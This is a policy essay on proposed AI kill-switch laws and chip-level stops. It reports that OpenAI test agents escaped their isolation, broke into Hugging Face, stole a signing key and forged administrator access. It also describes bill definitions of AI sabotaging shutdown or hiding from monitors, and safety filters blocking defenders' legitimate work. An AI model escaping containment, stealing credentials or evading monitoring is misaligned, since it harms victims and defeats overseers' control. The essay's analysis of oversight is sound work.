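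The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), in the text Lieu published, covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill therefore doesn't cover chip makers or a person who downloads an open model and runs it privately.

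Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop the model from answering requests, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure as well, and would do all of this through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

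The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
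- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is very broad, because AI models often pursue a goal in a way nobody intended, for example by cheating on a programming task. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a system that disobeys instructions while running critical infrastructure or gets hold of its own weights, but the definition isn't limited to them. But the bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing", which might rule out the Hugging Face intrusion itself, since OpenAI's models had escaped from a test.

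The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order, but does not need approval from them or from a judge. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security checks compliance and reports to Congress.

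A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken one would last until the Secretary or a court ended it.

Few companies would risk waiting for the court before obeying. The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day, so a company with $500 million in annual revenue could owe a year's revenue after 25 days. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

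The bill does not require anyone to secure the shutdown mechanism, although CISA would publish voluntary shutdown standards that might cover it. This matters less than it would for chips. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out each order itself and that Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. The government would therefore hold no stop key that could be stolen. A criminal could still forge an order, and the bill does not require a way for companies to check that an order is genuine. With $20 million a day at stake, a company's staff might well stop the model first and check afterwards. Congress could easily fix this by requiring signed orders.

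Rep. Ted Lieu said in an interview on 6 August that Congress needed to get the bill "across the finish line this year" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but the developer would decide when to use it. That would prevent a repeat of the June order only if the government gave up its other powers. It would also leave the decision to the company that loses money from a shutdown. On 16 September Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.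 He suggested that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. The Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary procedure.

### Would officials use it for other things?

An emergency power could spread to other uses even if officials act in good faith. Most of the effort goes into building the capability and obtaining legal authority for it. Once both exist, each additional use takes little effort, and an official with an urgent problem will look for the fastest tool available. The law restrains that official only as far as it spells out the original purpose.

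This is roughly what happened in June. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. When officials wanted a model withdrawn quickly, they took a power they had mostly used against Chinese chip buyers and applied it to the citizens of every allied country. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute asked whether the government now had a kill switch for American AI companies "every time a vulnerability surfaces". The case is good evidence that officials will stretch an existing power in what they believe is an emergency, but weaker evidence that such uses become permanent, because the government lifted the restriction in less than three weeks.

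Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act can cite the same episode in its favour. Officials improvised in June partly because no law fitted the situation, and the Act would at least make them name an incident and report to Congress. They would also have had trouble justifying the June order under the Act, because nobody had alleged ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and the partner's demonstration may have counted as testing. But the Act does not repeal or limit the export power, so if Homeland Security found that the Act did not apply, Commerce could send the same letter again.

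The bill's scope could also expand. The Secretary would revise the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, after considering factors such as the burden on small businesses, and could widen them without a vote in Congress. The bill also reaches well beyond emergencies by requiring companies to be able to suspend any account that they or the Secretary identify as posing a risk of a "violation of law or the terms of service". It does not clearly allow the Secretary to order such suspensions until a covered incident has occurred. Still, companies would have to build a tool for cutting off individual lawbreakers, and a later Congress could let officials use it routinely by changing only a few words.

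That clause exposes a conflict between limiting the damage a stop can do and keeping it within its purpose. A stop that can target one account does far less damage if it is stolen or triggered by a false alarm than one that halts everything, but it is also much more useful to officials in their ordinary work. Few problems call for shutting down a model with hundreds of millions of users, whereas police, tax inspectors and sanctions officers could all find a use for suspending one person's account. In the encryption dispute, the demand for access was constant because almost any investigation might benefit from reading someone's messages. Pressure to use a stop for new purposes would probably be strong if it could target single accounts and weak if it could only halt whole models.

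The bill would also let Homeland Security verify that a company has obeyed a shutdown order, through audits, operating data, on-site inspections and other forensic review. Some of that data may show what customers were doing. Inspectors might never look at a customer's requests, but the bill sets no limit on what they may see or keep.

Much depends on who is in office. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to use the new power. The same administration had sent the June letter and called Anthropic a supply chain risk during a contract dispute. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the defence secretary had celebrated the order. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but it shows why a company might want the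 law to define an incident narrowly, whichever party holds power.

### Can courts and legislatures check a stop?

Defenders of remote stops can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that people notice when a popular AI model stops working, whereas secret surveillance can go on for years without its targets finding out. Customers can complain, journalists can investigate, companies can sue and legislators can hold hearings, which may deter officials from misusing the power.

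The June case supports the part about publicity. Anthropic announced the order the day it arrived, and the press had the letter by 16 June. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that the government had exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

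The checks were much slower than the stop. Anthropic disabled the models within hours, while Legion took 11 days to file its suit. The government lifted the controls a week later, apparently to defuse the anger they had caused. Public pressure may well have worked, but a court would have had very little time to act. Police generally need a judge's approval in advance for an ordinary wiretap, but Commerce needed none for the stop, and Homeland Security would need none under the AI Kill Switch Act.

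An outage also does not reveal why it happened. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and Just Security urged Commerce to end speculation by explaining the threat and how to remedy it. The Act would improve on this somewhat by requiring the Secretary to explain each order to Congress, but it sets no deadline for that report and does not require the Secretary to publish it. Nonpublic information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom of information laws.

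A small shutdown is easier to hide than a large one. If the letter had covered a single foreign customer, Anthropic could have complied without anyone else noticing. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) gives the example of Karim Khan, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It corrected this after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose its service. Even a parliament had difficulty finding out who was responsible. Chavez proposes requiring the government to state which authority it is using, so that nobody can pass off an official cutoff as the company's own decision.

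Sometimes the threat of a stop is enough. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to cut the Swiss bank MBaer off from the US financial system. The next day the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised its proposal. MBaer was already in serious trouble at home, so the threat was probably not the only cause. An AI company threatened with a shutdown could give in just as quickly, for instance by dropping a feature that officials dislike. Courts can rarely review such a threat if no order has been issued.

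The visibility reply is therefore strongest for the disaster people fear most, a sudden shutdown of a major model, and weakest for selective cutoffs and private threats. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) said in October that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill settles who would act for hosted models, since the Secretary would give the order and the company would carry it out, but when a shutdown would be justified is still very loosely defined.

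### When other governments want a say

Abelson and colleagues thought in 2015 that conflicting national demands might be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access. The obstacle is smaller for hosted AI models. A government needs no special key to order a company to stop serving customers on its territory, and the company can turn a model off in one country and leave it on in another, so two countries with opposite demands can often both get what they want. The June order affected users worldwide because it applied by citizenship, which Anthropic couldn't check.

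But the country where the operator is based has far more power than the rest, because it can order the operator to stop the model everywhere. Other countries have already reacted to this. When the European Commission presented a package of technology laws in June, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. One proposed law would sort cloud and AI services into four levels by how free they are from foreign control, and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work.

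Virkkunen also objected to the American CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Chavez thinks she treated two different powers as one. He calls the power to cut off a service the "kill switch" and the power to obtain data the "long arm", and notes that US law keeps them apart. They also call for different remedies. If a European customer encrypts its stored files and keeps the key, an American company can hand over only scrambled data, but it can still turn off the service. Chavez considers European ownership an incomplete defence against the kill switch because a European company may depend on American chips, software or updates.

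The cryptographers had expected every government to demand its own copy of the key. After the June order, leaders of some G7 countries reportedly discussed a channel that would restore access for vetted allies and firms, and EU officials later made a similar request. So far, allies have mostly tried to escape the American switch or negotiate how it is used. A domestic switch has some appeal too, and a proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill raises the idea.

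For chips, the obstacle is as serious as it was for encryption. A chip with a built-in stop can be stopped by the same authority in every country, and China summoned Nvidia in 2025 over the suspicion that its chips contained one. A foreign government might accept American chips with a stop if it could use the stop too. But if any one of several governments could stop a chip, each additional government would be another source of outages. If each had a 2% chance in any year of ordering a stop that the others considered unjustified, the annual chance of at least one such stop would be about 18% with ten governments acting independently.

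The manufacturer could instead give each government sole control over the chips in its own country. That might suit a government worried about dangerous AI systems at home, but it would be useless against smuggling, because a smuggled chip would come under the control of the country it reached, and that country's government might want the chip.

A promise of restraint might be an easier way to reassure buyers. Chavez suggests that Washington promise to cut off trusted partners only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing model weights. It would normally give them notice and a chance to fix the problem, and would keep hospitals and other essential services running even during a full cutoff. He wants Congress eventually to write these limits into law, because a president can cancel an executive promise overnight and would still have the power to cut off service.

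The US government has made a firmer commitment once before. The military used to degrade the civilian GPS signal deliberately, a practice called Selective Availability. The government ended it in 2000 and committed in 2007 to building future satellites without the capability. Chavez considers this a limited precedent because the cutoffs that allies now fear concern cloud and AI services. For chips, though, the parallel is close. If a chip has a stop circuit, its foreign buyer has to trust every future American government to keep its word. Leaving the circuit out removes that need, because nobody can add it after the chip leaves the factory.

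## Would a mandated stop prevent enough harm to justify the risk?

Leaving a stop circuit out of a chip is a loss only if the circuit would have prevented harm. Opponents of exceptional access to encrypted data have long doubted that it would prevent much harm, because serious criminals could switch to products without it while everyone else bore the risk. Criminals would have had many products to choose from, since Schneier and two colleagues counted 865 encryption products in 2016, 546 of them from outside the United States.

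### Models and chips that a stop would not reach

Someone planning a crime with AI can likewise pick a model that nobody can switch off. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act leaves out open-weight models. He called them a difficult problem because people who download a model can change whatever they like in it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

How much this weakens the Act depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap at about three months in October 2025. There is no firm figure for late 2026, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says other developers' models, including open-source ones, will "soon" be able to do what OpenAI's own agents did in July, which is the kind of ability that worries Congress. With a three-month gap, a stop that covers only closed models would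 keep a new ability from a determined criminal for about that long. Defenders could use that time to repair the weaknesses the new models find, but the mechanism and its risks would remain for years.

A stop built into chips could halt an open model, but only on chips that have it, and no chip sold so far does. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If every new chip had a stop from the first day of such growth, older chips would make up 10% of the total after two years. But those chips would still have as much AI computing power as the whole world had when the mandate began, which is enough to run any model that existed then.

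Smuggled chips are a smaller gap at present. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A licence-renewal design could stop such chips in future if the authority knew which licences to refuse. An order to the operator of a hosted model would not stop them or a stolen copy of the model running on someone else's machines.

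The argument about evasion is strong against a stop meant for criminals but much weaker against one meant for accidents. It assumes that somebody wants to avoid the stop, and in an accident nobody does. A company that loses control of its own model did not choose that model to escape regulation. The most capable models, which are probably the hardest to control, are also mostly held by a few companies that Congress can easily find.

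### The case for preparing a halt

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that advanced AI will escape human control. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and treat chips as the main point of control. Their paper grades 35 measures by technical readiness. In their view, restrictions applied at a data centre face no technical hurdles, but controls built into the chip have no working prototype.

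They think a dangerous system would be fairly simple to shut down while it ran only in data centres. If it had copied itself to many personal computers, they think finding it could be "effectively impossible", and they do not know whether anyone could stop it. As last resorts, they suggest researching measures such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Using either by mistake would do far more damage than wrongly shutting down AI chips.

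They conclude that governments must build the necessary infrastructure before they need it. They concede that this would greatly expand official power over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous systems after their release would take far more intrusive measures and might still fail. This is a good argument for acting early, but it supports a kill switch only as part of a larger programme, because most of the plans they examine also depend on keeping model weights secure and restricting open releases. One of their plans needs no remote stop. It would pause the production of new AI chips, and rival countries could verify the pause from satellite images and electricity use. This plan would create no key for anyone to steal, but it would cost the chip industry far more than a stop mechanism would.

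### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face as a reason to pass it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they turned an internal server for software packages into a message board, then used the same server to reach the internet.

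| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised server offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
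| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Hugging Face's own dates for the attack, 9 to 13 July, are slightly wider, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI had a switch throughout but did not know enough to use it in time. It interrupted the tests in early July and started stopping them again on the day of the second alert. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that the company's monitoring did not warn the researchers running the test. Some warnings did arrive, but staff misjudged them. If staff had ended the test on 27 June and kept it closed, it would have stopped two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI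 says the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the importance of the message board, and accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

A government order could not have helped. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it, so Homeland Security would not have known where to send an order. OpenAI worked that out a week after the attack had ended. The Act might not have applied anyway, because it exempts structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it also covers only systems offered to outside customers, and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. The Act would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, and OpenAI publicly admitted this one only 13 days after the agents returned to the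 internet.

Still, parts of the episode favour the bill's supporters, because stopping everything took time. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July. A legal duty to maintain and rehearse a procedure for complete shutdown might have helped them find it sooner.

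On 13 July the agents also stole the signing key that the package server used for its login credentials, and forged administrator access with it. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the stolen material in the server's storage and also used it to forge administrator access. AI systems are therefore among the unauthorised parties who might steal a stop key, at least if the key is on a networked machine. The theft is also a reason to want a stop that does not depend on the operator's own software, since the agents had gained control of some of that software.

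### Thierer and the bill's supporters

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, published a few weeks before OpenAI's full account, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with an intrusion. In this case, the timeline supports him. He also called the power "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways", but he gave no estimate, and too few cases of misuse are recorded to make one.

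He also objects that a legal minimum can become "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet and then make no effort to exceed. That does happen with regulation, but it is a weak reason to have no minimum if many organisations already fall below it. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks sells security products, and those organisations mostly use AI rather than develop it, so the Act would not cover them. Still, the figure suggests that people adopt agents before working out how to stop them.

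Thierer adds that American law does not bind Chinese developers and that the Act could put American ones at a disadvantage. He compares the Act with drone regulation, under which years of approvals helped China dominate the market. The comparison is rather strained, because the Act requires a company to be able to turn off its model but does not make the company wait for permission to sell it. His point about foreign models is harder to answer, because Americans could be attacked with a Chinese model that no American official can stop.

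Supporters start from the fact that no federal law requires a developer to keep a working means of intervention, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) stresses. OpenAI could stop its agents, but the next company has no obligation to be able to stop its own.

Lieu's best argument in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) comes from the June export order: "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." If officials will order stops with or without the Act, some of the risk of misuse already exists. A law with milder options could then reduce the damage from each mistake, provided officials used it instead of their export power.

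### A break-even test

These arguments concern different quantities, and a simple inequality shows how they fit together. A mandate pays for itself if

q·e·H > r·L + C

Here q is the yearly chance of an emergency in which ordinary control fails, e is the chance that the stop then works, and H is the harm it averts. The yearly chance that someone misuses the stop is r, the loss from each misuse is L, and the yearly cost of running the system is C. The values of r and C should include only the risk and cost that the mandate adds.

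Take r = 1%, L = $10 billion, C = $0.1 billion, e = 0.5 and H = $1 trillion. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The expected yearly cost is 0.01 × $10 billion + $0.1 billion = $0.2 billion. The stop saves an average of 0.5 × $1 trillion = $500 billion per emergency, so the mandate breaks even when

q = 0.2 / 500 = 0.0004

or 0.04% a year, which is one emergency in 2,500 years. Changing e and L moves that threshold a long way:

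| Chance that the stop works (e) | L = $1 billion | L = $10 billion | L = $100 billion | L = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 2% | 11% | Never pays |

In the bottom right corner the threshold is above 100%, so the mandate would lose money even if an emergency were certain every year.

Three probabilities multiply to give e: that the dangerous system is somewhere the stop can reach, that someone notices in time, and that the mechanism works. With values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, e is about 0.5. If the chance of noticing in time falls to 0.1, e drops to about 0.07 and the threshold rises from 0.04% to 0.28%. At Hugging Face nobody noticed in time, so e was zero even though the model was within reach and the switch worked. Better monitoring would raise the value of every kind of stop, including those operators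 already have, and it requires no new stop key.

Moreover, e applies only after ordinary control has failed, and whatever caused that failure may also defeat the stop. The Act relies on the company's own controls to carry out an order, which works well if the company can stop its model but refuses to. It adds little if the model has taken over those controls or the company doesn't know that anything is wrong. A stop in the chip might survive a takeover of the operator's software, but it would also have a larger L, because one key could halt many companies at once.

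L also depends on who is using the model when it stops. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A shutdown order during a large attack could similarly deprive defenders of their tools, unless they had a model that nobody could switch off. Open models would therefore reduce the harm from a false stop, even though they also limit what a stop can achieve.

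The two camps mostly dispute different inputs. Nvidia's objections concern r and L. Thierer argues for a low e and a high r, and his warnings about competition amount to a high C. Supporters talk mainly about q and H, though some also claim C could be negative. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, for example, compares the Act to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects developers with reliable controls to win more customers. There is no evidence yet either way.

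H is the most problematic term because it has no agreed upper limit. Barnett and colleagues include human extinction among the possible outcomes. If H is $100 trillion, the threshold in the first example falls to 0.0004% a year, and almost any measure with some chance of working would pass. An objector can reply that the same reasoning would justify a badly designed stop as readily as a good one. With stakes that high, it is more useful to compare ways of spending the same money, such as a stop key, better monitoring or tighter security for model weights.

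Of the disputed inputs, e is the easiest to investigate. A regulator could hold unannounced drills and measure how long a company takes to shut down every copy after the first warning. In July, OpenAI took ten days from the alert on the 19th.
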